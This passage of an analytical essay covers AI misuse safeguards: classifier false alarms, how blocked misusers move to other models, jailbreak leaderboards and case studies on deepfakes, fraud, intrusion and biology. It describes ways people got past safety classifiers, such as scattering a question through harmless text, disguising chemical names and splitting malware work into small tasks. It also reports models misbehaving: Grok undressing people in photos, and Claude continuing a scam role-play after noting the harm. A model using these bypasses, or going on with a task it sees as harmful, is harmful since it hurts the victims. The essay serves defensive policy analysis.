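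For these users, a fallback can cost far more than $1. Companies that reached Fable 5 through the API, the connection that software uses, got only a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves. If a blocked request costs a security tester an hour of work worth $50 and the harm at stake is $1,000, the threshold rises to nearly 5%. A precision of 1.9% is then too low to justify even blocking the request.

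The National Research Council worried that false alarms would drive people with rare skills out of government laboratories. AI developers run a similar risk if false alarms convince the people who find and fix software flaws that the best models aren't worth the trouble.

### Attackers adapt and reviewers tire

A recall of 95% applies to the attacks a developer has tested, and misusers will look for others. Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that got past the older classifiers. In one, the attacker scattered pieces of a forbidden question through harmless material and had the model reassemble it. In the other, the model disguised its answer, for instance by using innocent names for chemicals. If such tricks reduced recall from 95% to 20%, the service in the example would catch 20 harmful sessions a day instead of 95 and still produce 5,000 false alarms.

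An attacker who uses disguise to get past the classifier may receive worse help from the model. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of this sort to Claude Opus 4, its score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. But the difference between the two suggests that somebody could find a method that harms the answers less.

The National Research Council worried that spies would learn how to beat a polygraph, since they have the most reason to. Similarly, if the most dangerous misusers learn to evade a classifier, the remaining alarms will come from harmless users and careless misusers, and acting on them will prevent less harm than if the misusers caught were average.

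Human reviewers can correct a classifier's mistakes only if there are few enough alarms to examine properly. At ten minutes each, 50,000 alarms a day would require more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. The lower false-positive rate would reduce that to about 106, and the second check would reduce it to three.

Even with enough staff, people stop taking an alarm seriously when it is usually wrong. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. A misuse reviewer who sees 53 false alarms for each true one has much more reason to lose faith. If tired reviewers dismiss half of the true alarms instead of a tenth, the share of harmful sessions that the whole system catches falls from 86% to 48%, even though the classifier has not changed.

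## Whether blocked misusers go elsewhere

Even a correct alarm prevents harm only if the misuser doesn't cause the same harm some other way. A scammer whose account OpenAI closes can open one with another company within minutes. If the scam then continues as before, closing the account has reduced misuse of OpenAI's service but hasn't helped the victims.

Criminologists use the term displacement when blocked offending moves to another place, time, method, target or offender. Displacement is not inevitable, though many people assume it is. A measure can also reduce offending beyond the places or uses it covers, which is called diffusion of benefits. For example, burglars who hear about extra police patrols may avoid the surrounding streets too, because they don't know where the patrols stop.

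### Six kinds of displacement

| What changes | Example from crime | Example from AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A drug dealer moves to the next street | A banned user switches to another company's model |
| Time | Burglars wait until a patrol has gone home | An attacker waits for a new model, hoping its safeguards are weaker |
| Target | A thief picks an older car with no steering lock | A scammer writes to victims in a language that the classifier handles badly |
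| Method | A burglar uses the front door after gates close off the back alley | A fraudster recycles old scam emails instead of generating new ones |
| Offence | A burglar takes up shoplifting | Someone refused help with ransomware turns to investment fraud |
| Offender | Another dealer takes over an arrested dealer's customers | A rival reseller takes over the customers of one that the developer has banned |

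The developer's safeguards may still catch a blocked misuser who returns to the same service under a new account, but not one who moves to another developer's service.

Criminologists call displacement benign when offenders move to a less serious crime, such as from burglary to shoplifting, and malign when the move leaves things worse than before. Displacement might be malign when a misuser leaves a monitored service to run a model on their own computer, where nobody can look for warning signs.

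### Evidence from ordinary crime

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, looked for both effects in 102 evaluations of situational prevention. The evaluations contained 574 separate observations, because several of them checked for more than one kind of movement. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%. The table uses the breakdown in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police. (Its rows add up to 572.)

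| What changed | Observations | Showing displacement | Showing diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Displacement and diffusion look equally common only when the observations about place are included. Among the other 300 observations, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in 17%. A misuser who switches models is arguably changing tools more than location, so these less encouraging figures may be the better guide for AI. The main worry about bans on resellers and scam companies is that new offenders will replace the old ones, and nobody counted how often that happened.

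The percentages show how often there was any sign of displacement, not how much crime moved. In the 13 studies where Guerette and Bowers could compare the amounts, the displaced crime was on average smaller than the reduction, so the measures still reduced crime overall. The individual judgements were rough. Two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation had evidence "consistent with" displacement, but the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* acknowledges that many of the evaluations were too weakly designed to show whether it had occurred.

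Studies of policing have similar results. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, pooled 16 evaluations of policing focused on particular areas. Crime fell significantly in those areas and tended to fall slightly in the areas around them, although the drop in the surrounding areas could have been chance. The College of Policing describes another review, of policing in crime hot spots, in which the drop in crime nearby was small but statistically significant and only one study had significant displacement.

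Most of this research could detect only crime that moved a short distance, because researchers usually compared a treated area with the streets immediately around it, before and after the change. They would have missed offenders who scattered across the city or switched to crimes the police rarely hear about, such as online fraud.

*Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in Bogotá, Colombia, that had a much better chance of finding such movement. The researchers worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 streets to extra policing, better municipal services such as lighting and clean-up, both, or neither. On the 756 streets with extra policing, patrol time rose from 92 to 169 minutes a day for eight months. The researchers also tracked reported crime on nearly 78,000 other streets within 250 metres.

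They estimate that the two measures prevented about 100 crimes on the treated streets, while reported crime in the whole city rose by about 800, or 2%. That implies about 900 extra crimes elsewhere, or roughly one for every 90 nearby streets. A trial with 30 or 40 hot spots would almost certainly have failed to detect an increase spread so thinly. The estimate is uncertain, and the true effect on total crime could be zero. But in the published version, Blattman and colleagues (2021) ruled out a total reduction of more than 2%, which is disappointing for a near doubling of patrols.

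Reported property crimes rose by an estimated 990, while violent crimes fell by 177. The fall in violence could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of crime was statistically significant. Blattman and colleagues suggest that thieves still had a reason to steal on the next street, while people prevented from committing a crime of passion often didn't commit it later.

Displaced AI misuse would probably be even harder to see. If one developer banned 1,000 scammers and they spread evenly across 20 other services, each service would gain 50, and none would notice them among its millions of users. The developer that banned them would see 1,000 fewer scammers on its own service and might think the problem had gone away.

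### Card fraud after chip and PIN

Criminals can easily copy the magnetic strip on a bank card, so in the 2000s British banks introduced cards with a PIN and a chip, which is much harder to copy. At first, criminals responded by using copied cards in countries whose cash machines didn't check for a chip. In the first half of 2007, card fraud within the UK was 4% lower than a year earlier, at £155 million, but fraud on British cards in other countries was up 126%, at £109 million, according to The Independent (2007). Fraud at home had fallen by about £6 million, while fraud abroad had risen by about £61 million. The chips may not have caused all of that rise, but the trade body for card payments blamed them for driving criminals overseas.

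Other countries then adopted chips too, which left fewer places to use a copied card. Losses from counterfeit British cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) attributes the long decline to chips in the UK and their spread around the world.

Australia had the same problem within its own borders. Its shops switched to chip readers before its cash machines, which had to be upgraded by the end of 2016. King (2019), in *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment*, reports that counterfeit fraud rose in the meantime, because criminals could still use copied cards at the machines, and then fell sharply in 2017.

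Chips can't protect purchases made online or by phone, where the buyer only has to supply the card's details. Total losses on British cards rose by 55% between 2010 and 2017, and fraud on these remote purchases was one of the main causes. King thinks criminals shifted to remote fraud once chips had blocked the alternatives, but also notes that it would have grown anyway because people were buying more online. In the United States, fraud on in-person payments fell from 12.2 to 9.3 cents per $100 between 2015 and 2016, as shops adopted chips, while fraud on remote payments rose from 15.5 to 18.7 cents. Finch interviewed British fraudsters before and after Britain's switch to chip and PIN, and *Strategies of Adaptation and Diversification* (2011) likewise suggests that they moved to methods that didn't require a PIN.

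Banks responded by adding checks to online purchases, such as one-time passcodes sent to the customer's phone. Criminals now trick customers into revealing the codes. The average loss per case of remote fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, but the number of cases more than doubled, to 3.2 million, so total losses barely changed. Criminals must work harder for the same money, and many more people have to report fraud and replace their cards.

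Even so, fraud on British cards fell relative to spending, from 8.4p per £100 in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025. Many measures contributed, and some fraudsters may have stopped targeting cards. In 2025, losses from scams that persuade people to pay for fake investments, relationships or goods rose by 35% to £437 million, while most types of scam that divert a genuine payment to a criminal's account declined. UK Finance notes that banks can often interrupt a diverted payment by checking the recipient's name, but that this check is of little use when the victim trusts the scammer.

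### Websites that sell attacks

For a few dollars, anyone can hire a booter, a service that knocks a website offline by flooding it with traffic. This is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Booter customers need hardly any skill, so they are a good comparison for people who rely on AI to do their hacking.

In December 2022, police seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues studied the results in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), using visits to the seized addresses and several separate counts of attacks. More than half of the seized sites came back under new addresses, typically within a day, but most of their customers didn't follow, and traffic was 80–90% lower than before. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, but only for about six weeks. When police seized 13 more addresses in May 2023, the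 number of attacks hardly changed.

Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a later summary by the researchers, explains that many smaller booters produced the recovery, while two large ones survived both rounds and remained steady. The customers, the attacks, or both had therefore moved to services the police hadn't reached, though no single rival took over the market.

Six weeks of fewer attacks still has some value, especially around Christmas, when attacks on online games tend to increase. Some operators also gave up and tried to sell their code. Few visitors to the seized addresses had tried to hide their location, which suggests most were inexperienced. The researchers argue that driving away such casual customers would be a success even if committed criminals stayed.

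Police can also prepare for displacement. When they seized AlphaBay, a hidden online market for illegal goods, many users moved to a rival, Hansa, without knowing Dutch police were monitoring its server. Before the 2022 seizures, Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters to attract displaced customers and warned those who registered that they were breaking the law.

Warning potential users may sometimes work better than seizing websites, because warnings can reduce demand rather than send it to another supplier. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency ran search adverts telling people in Britain who looked for booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, that using them was illegal. The adverts cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the benefit disappeared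 soon after the adverts stopped.

Police have now combined the two approaches on a larger scale. In April 2026, 21 countries seized 53 more addresses and sent warnings to over 75,000 users, according to Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* (2026). Many booters were still operating after almost a decade of arrests and seizures.

### When people move and when they give up

Displacement is most likely when offenders have a strong motive, a close substitute is available and switching is easy. The economist Melissa Dell found that drug traffickers in Mexico moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased, as one would expect in such a profitable business. But motives vary a lot even among ordinary criminals. In a 1984 study by Bennett and Wright, only 43% of the burglars interviewed said they would look for another target if something stopped them from committing a burglary.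 Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

Blocked offenders may also have no good substitute. In the early 1990s, New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines, and crimes at the machines fell without any sign that robbers had turned to banks. Robbing a bank is much riskier than robbing someone who has just withdrawn money.

How hard it is to switch often depends on familiarity. A burglar who moves to a new neighbourhood has to learn its escape routes and find out which houses are empty. AI misusers can switch much more easily, because most chatbots work in the same way and they can paste the same request into another one. Switching is harder for an organised operation. The romance scam that OpenAI shut down had connected its models to an automated chatbot, so it would have had to connect the chatbot to another company's model and check that the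 new model could hold a convincing conversation.

The studies of ordinary crime therefore probably understate how readily people who misuse AI for profit will move to another model when blocked. They may be a better guide to how someone would behave who wants to make a cruel fake image of a classmate and might not bother to try a second model.

### How much harm a block averts

Let d be the share of blocked misusers who move elsewhere, and h the harm they do there as a fraction of the harm they would have done here. Then:

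harm averted = blocked harm × (1 − d × h)

If 60% of blocked misusers move elsewhere and do half as much harm there, d × h is 0.3, so the block prevents 70% of the harm. The table shows other combinations.

| Share who move (d) | They do 20% as much harm (h = 0.2) | Half as much (h = 0.5) | Just as much (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | 85% | 70% |
| 60% | 88% | 70% | 40% |
| 90% | 82% | 55% | 10% |

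The block becomes nearly useless only in the bottom right corner, where almost everyone switches to a substitute that is just as good. It's therefore a mistake to dismiss a safeguard merely because many misusers will go elsewhere, since the substitute may work less well for them.

Counting people instead of harm can easily make d too small. Suppose a developer blocks 90 casual misusers who would each have done 1 unit of harm and ten professionals who would each have done 10, for a total of 190 units. All ten professionals and 18 of the casual misusers go elsewhere. They make up 28% of the people blocked but account for 118 of the 190 units, or 62% of the harm. If h is 0.5, the block averts 69% of the harm, whereas counting people would give 86%.

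The value of h can also exceed 1. A criminal who moves to a model with no monitoring might operate for longer than on the original service, where the developer would eventually have noticed. If 90% of misusers moved and each did 20% more harm than before, the block would increase total harm by 8%. This is probably rare, but it's a reason for a developer to consider where a misuser will go before closing an account it is already watching.

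The formula leaves out diffusion of benefits, which would raise the total if news of a developer's bans discouraged people from misusing other models. It also treats d and h as fixed, although both can rise as people find alternatives. The December 2022 booter seizures clearly averted some harm in the first weeks, but once attack numbers had recovered, d × h was probably close to 1.

### How good the alternatives are

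Some misusers already use several companies' models, as the app studio with the fake dating personas did. If one company blocks them, they can shift more of their work to the others.

How far blocked misusers get depends partly on how easily they can defeat other models' safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared four leading models in July 2026 for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. It tested common types of jailbreak in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and hacking. It classed a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one area.

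| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 guided by experts | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

Timm and colleagues estimate that the cost of defeating a model's safeguards varies more than a hundredfold between models, and warn that terrorists could try different models until they find one that will help them. Someone who had spent weeks failing to get past Fable 5's safeguards could have defeated Grok 4.5's for less than the price of many video games.

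The test doesn't measure how much harm that person could then do. A jailbroken model can help an attacker only as far as its abilities allow, so moving to a weaker model lowers h even if that model answers every question. The results also differed by subject. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 but none in its successor, Grok 4.5, which did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four areas. The team left out jailbreaks that adapt to a particular model's responses, so the zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't mean nobody can defeat their safeguards.

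Open-weight models are a harder problem because anyone can download them and run them on their own hardware. The developer can't then ban users, review conversations or recall the copies, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing. The help an attacker can get from the best open-weight model sets a minimum for h, however good other companies' safeguards are. That minimum rises each time someone publishes a more capable open-weight model.

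### What a jailbreak adds

The bypass that led to the June 2026 export controls shows what happens when h is close to 1. Weaker models could reproduce the output it obtained from Fable 5, and even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, could write the code that exploited a flaw. So the classifier Anthropic trained in response could prevent harm only by people who gave up instead of trying another model.

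This is the reasoning behind counterfactual harm, the harm that would not have happened without a particular model or jailbreak. After the June episode, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity that begins with this question. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0, which is merely informational, to 4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

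| Axis | What reviewers ask |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models? |
| Breadth | How many different attacks or targets does it work on? |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack? |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker learn about it? |

The four scores are added to give the level, but a jailbreak with zero capability gain gets a 0 and isn't scored further. Without this rule, a well-known trick that anyone could use might score highly even if it gave attackers nothing they couldn't already find. The June bypass would probably get a 0. Reviewers can raise the final level if they think the calculation understates the danger, for example when someone combines several jailbreaks, but they can't lower it.

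The scale rates a jailbreak as more serious if it helps experts than if it helps only novices. That makes sense for the most sophisticated attacks, but it could understate the danger from people with little skill. A novice may have access to public tools but be unable to use them until a model explains each step.

A bigger difficulty is that each developer's score depends on what other developers allow. Suppose five companies' models all have the same weakness. Each company can correctly say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing, because attackers could use the other four. All five therefore get a 0, and none has much reason to fix the weakness, even though attackers would lose something valuable if all five fixed it.

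Anthropic applies the same reasoning when it treats the search for software flaws as low-risk if other models can already find them. This is sensible for a company acting alone, but it means a competitor with weak safeguards can change what a careful company considers worth blocking.

### When one developer's safeguards aren't enough

Suppose five companies each offer an equally capable model, and misuse of each model causes 20 units of harm a year. A perfect safeguard exists, but 90% of the misusers it blocks move to a model without it and do just as much harm there. Once all five companies have adopted the safeguard, those who move have to use a much weaker model, where they do 30% as much harm.

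| Companies with the safeguard | Harm blocked | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 |
| 4 | 80 | 8 |
| 5 | 100 | 73 |

The first company to adopt the safeguard averts only 2 units of harm, even though it pays for the whole safeguard and annoys its honest customers. The fifth averts another 65. Companies acting separately will therefore tend to do too little, and a rule that covers only the four most conscientious companies will look like a failure until the fifth joins.

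A company can prevent much more harm on its own if its model is well ahead of the others, because the alternatives are poor. This advantage shrinks as competitors catch up. If 90% of misusers move, and h rises steadily from 0.2 to 1 over a year, a safeguard averts 82% of the blocked harm at the start and 10% by the end, or 46% on average. During that year, defenders can use the stronger model to find and repair flaws before attackers get anything comparable.

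Card networks got laggards to adopt chips by changing who bore the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit card in a shop. Under the new rules, the loss fell on whichever of the shop and the card's issuer hadn't adopted chips. The change took effect in American shops in October 2015, and roughly three years later about two thirds of them accepted chip cards. A law could similarly make AI developers pay for some of the harm done with models that lack safeguards their competitors already use. Such a law would be much harder to enforce than the card rules, because a card payment leaves a record of where the fraud happened, while a victim of hacking may never learn which model the attacker used.

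So far, AI companies have mostly relied on voluntary cooperation. Anthropic is developing its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and has called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Anthropic would benefit commercially if competitors had to match safeguards it already has, though the proposal may still be right. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard under which no common jailbreak should reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or hacking. Timm and colleagues argue that developers could meet this standard using publicly described defences several companies have already deployed.

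A standard of this kind would make it harder for misusers blocked by one commercial service to switch to another. It would do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so it would help most with capabilities that no open-weight model yet has.

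## How the right mix changes with the type of harm

Developers have limited staff and can only inconvenience users so much, so they have to divide their effort between targeting (account-level enforcement against the worst misusers) and friction. The right division depends largely on how much of the harm comes from a few committed people, which varies between kinds of misuse.

### When targeting beats friction

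Suppose casual misusers do 1,000 units of harm in total, and ten committed misusers do the rest. Friction stops 80% of the casual misusers' harm, because most of them give up, but only 10% of the committed misusers' harm. Targeting stops half of the committed misusers' harm but none of the casual misusers', because investigators never pursue people who each do so little.

| Harm done by the ten | Their share of all harm | Friction cuts total harm by | Targeting cuts total harm by |
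|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 45% | 25% |
| 2,000 | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 16% | 45% |

More generally, let s be the share of harm done by the few. If friction stops a share a of the casual harm and b of the committed harm, it prevents a(1 − s) + bs of the total. If targeting stops a share t of the committed harm, it prevents ts. The two are equal when:

s = a / (a + t − b)

In this example, the crossover is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5 − 0.1), or two thirds, so targeting prevents more harm than friction only if the few do more than two thirds of the harm. In ordinary crime, the most active fifth of offenders commit 58% of offences, so if AI misuse were similar, friction would prevent more harm at these rates. But the rates are invented, and changing them moves the crossover a lot.

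| Changed assumption | Targeting wins if the few do more than |
|---|---|
| None | 67% of the harm |
| Targeting stops 80% of the committed harm | 53% |
| Targeting stops 25% of the committed harm | 84% |
| Friction stops only 40% of the casual harm | 50% |
| Friction stops 40% of the committed harm | 89% |

Friction also leaves the remaining harm more concentrated. If the ten do 1,000 units of harm, they start out causing half of the total. After friction, they cause 900 of the remaining 1,100 units, or 82%, so targeting them becomes the obvious next step. Using both cuts the original harm by about 68%, assuming friction doesn't make the ten any harder to catch. A developer that studies misuse only after installing strong refusals will find a few people doing most of it, and may wrongly conclude that the refusals were never needed.

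The model includes only the harm prevented. When the ten do 1,000 units of harm, friction prevents 400 units more than targeting, so it is the better choice only if the extra burden it puts on honest users is less than 400 units. Displacement would reduce the benefit of both.

Real kinds of misuse differ in most of these respects.

| Harm | Misusers | Severity of one act | Base rate | Cost of blocking legitimate use | Evidence |
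|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Very many | Serious for the victim, but limited to a few people | Very high where a tool allows them | Low | Counts of images and requests |
| Fraud | Many, including organised businesses | Usually money | Unknown, probably higher than for attacks | High, because scams use ordinary text | Tests of models, and investigations |
| Network intrusion | Fewer, often repeat offenders | Up to thousands of organisations | Unknown, probably low | High, because defenders do similar work | Investigations by developers |
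| Biological weapons | Very few | Potentially millions of deaths | Extremely low | High for biologists, low for most others | Ambiguous research projects |

### Sexual deepfakes

Friction should be the main safeguard against sexual deepfakes, because many people will make them if it is easy. In late December 2025, the social network X let users edit any posted photo with one click through Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner, xAI. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children in photos. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

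The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives a broader estimate of 3 million sexualized images over 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It counted images of people in swimwear and didn't examine the prompts, so it can't show how many of the 3 million were made without consent. The figure for children comes from 101 images in a sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone could change it by about a fifth.

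Before Grok, many people wanted such images but couldn't make them. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found 17,702 requests on an online forum for someone to generate one, and only 62 got a response. *From Celebrities to Anyone* reports a higher response rate on 4chan, but still only about 23%. Grok gave these people a free tool that needed no skill. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports that the other five leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

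X first tried targeting the users who made illegal content. On 3 January it threatened to suspend them and to work with the police, but announced no fix to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). About six days later it limited image generation to paying subscribers, and the following week it announced a block on edits that undress real people.

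AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing fell from 53% in the last week of December to under 10% by 13–14 January. There was no comparison group, and some of the drop may have come from users losing interest. It's also hard to separate the effect of the paywall from that of the filters. Verified users, most of whom pay, had made 22% of the images before the paywall. If they had carried on as before and nobody else had subscribed, the paywall alone would have cut the number of images by 78%.

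False alarms are a minor problem when misuse is this common. If 41% of images are abusive, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about 93% of the images it flags will be abusive. Even a crude filter could have helped, since CIR's *Grok'd* found similar or repeated wording in more than half of the 1,625 abusive requests it analysed, all made in one hour on 7 January.

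CIR, a research organisation, also found that prolific posters made a substantial share of the requests, though it gave no figure. It recommends acting against repeat offenders as well as filtering, and points out that requiring billing details makes it harder for banned users to return.

Safeguards still need to target people who persist. In July, xAI sued a man for allegedly using Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). The publication Deepfake Watch reports that xAI accuses him of opening accounts under false identities and repeatedly rewording his prompts after Grok refused. xAI also says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation, leading to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, although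 investigations take time and several reports may concern one person.

People disagree about who is to blame. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* notes that xAI is a defendant in other cases, including one in London about whether a developer is responsible for what its users make. Blaming users is more plausible when they worked hard to defeat a safeguard, but during the December surge simple requests were enough.

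The European Union has chosen friction. Its ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such images (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026).

In Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*, Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, says it would cost most providers very little because they already block these images. That seems right, since few honest users need to undress a stranger in a photo. It's less clear what counts as a reasonable measure. *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*, also from Tech Policy Press, warns that no safeguard can prevent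 every such image and that providers may interpret the requirement differently.

Friction works only where the provider applies it. X's restrictions didn't cover Grok's own website and app, where people made much more explicit images. Dozens of sexual deepfakes were still on the website in June, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The operators of sites built to make fake nudes of people don't want to stop their own customers, and nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in the EU after its ban on AI nudification began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

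Some critics want regulators to enforce older laws instead. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that X should already have assessed Grok's risks under EU law. The EU's investigation had not produced an outcome by early December, 11 months after the surge.

Some evidence also suggests that laws don't reduce demand. After the United States passed the Take It Down Act, which targets the publication of intimate images without consent, a 4chan board used mainly to request sexual deepfakes received about 3,300 more posts than expected, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026). The statistical evidence for that increase is weak.

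### Fraud

Friction is less effective against fraud, because most of what a scammer asks for is ordinary. The best test of how much it helps comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with requests for help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a chief executive to trick staff into sending money.

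With advice from police and policy experts, they wrote sequences of 12 prompts that followed each fraud from planning to avoiding detection and reaching more victims. One version of each sequence stated the criminal purpose, while another hid it behind an innocent one, such as preparing a talk on security. An AI grader rated how usable each of the 20,088 responses was on a scale from 1 to 6.

The model refused or gave only generic information in 88.5% of cases, and 5.6% of responses included material that a fraudster could use immediately. Two models that had been retrained to remove their safeguards gave such material in 22.5% of responses. Refusals therefore reduce how often fraudsters get usable material, but anyone can download the two retrained models.

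Hiding the purpose raised the average score by 0.86 points. The supposed sender, whether a novice, a lone technician or an organised group, made much less difference. If friction stops more casual fraudsters than professional ones, the reason is probably that professionals keep trying, not that models are less likely to refuse any one of their requests.

Mai and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, used only simple jailbreaks and looked only at text, so today's models could help a fraudster more than the study found. They also measured the information models provide, while a large scam mostly needs labour. The Chinese studio with the fake dating personas gave Claude instructions that looked like those of an ordinary companion app. No single conversation revealed that customers were paying to talk to what they thought were real people, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the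 exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude mentioned the harm in its written reasoning but continued.

A refusal rule broad enough to stop the studio would also have stopped honest role-play apps. Developers should therefore rely mainly on targeting to stop scam businesses, and use refusals to discourage amateurs who ask outright for a scam. Banks and app stores also have to help, because they can see payments and products that an AI developer can't. But they can be fooled too, since the studio's apps could hide their outside payment pages during Apple's and Google's reviews.

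Taken alone, Mai and colleagues' results might suggest that AI adds little to fraud, while the studio case might suggest that it adds a great deal. Both could be right, because a model can be bad at teaching people to commit fraud and still do the work of a thousand employees.

### Network intrusion

Intrusion favours targeted safeguards because a small group of intruders can do enormous damage and many of their requests resemble a defender's. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate in Anthropic's September report broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work.

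Another case shows why refusals alone aren't enough. An Iranian operator used Claude to build malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into harmless-looking programming tasks and spread them over small sessions.

Verified access should support targeting, but some attackers have genuine credentials. One attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting software flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the attacker had broken into and extorted. That person could have shown a real record of reported flaws when applying for access.

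The main disagreement is about how much longer a few skilled groups will do most of the harm. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. In the model where the ten do 10,000 units of harm, casual harm would have to rise from 1,000 to more than 5,000 units before friction prevented more harm than targeting did. AI could plausibly bring in enough newcomers to cause that increase, but the published cases are too selective to show whether it has.

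People who expect many new attackers have good reason to want the public version of a model to refuse to write exploits. Others worry more that it would also refuse defenders. When the ten do 10,000 units of harm, friction prevents 1,800 units. If the same refusals kept defenders from repairing flaws that then caused 2,000 units, total harm would rise by 200.

### Biological weapons

In biology, developers have to choose safeguards without a set of past AI-assisted attacks to learn from. They have only hints, such as the five cases in Anthropic's report, and the scientists in those cases may have meant no harm.

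In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. The project aimed to find and engineer changes that would help the virus spread and evade the immune system. People could use the results to design vaccines or to make the virus more dangerous. The scientists appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. The request came through a platform that let dozens of life scientists use Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

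Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days. The operator then changed the platform to send biology prompts to other companies' more permissive models, and used Claude to write much of the code. Targeting achieved little here, and friction moved some of the requests to other models.

Friction worked better against a researcher who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages with two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The project continued, but with much less uplift than a stronger model could have given.

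The other three cases mostly got past the classifiers. In one, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The proposed research was on how viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system, and Anthropic's classifiers allowed it because the project focused on weakening the virus. Opus 5 also now answers many of the biology questions that Claude Fable 5 won't, so a user who triggers the fallback can still get substantial help.

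The last two projects redesigned toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to stop novices from making known weapons, so they let most of this work through. Anthropic concluded that no classifier could allow the benefits of such research while preventing the harm, and that only trusted users should get the most advanced biological capabilities.

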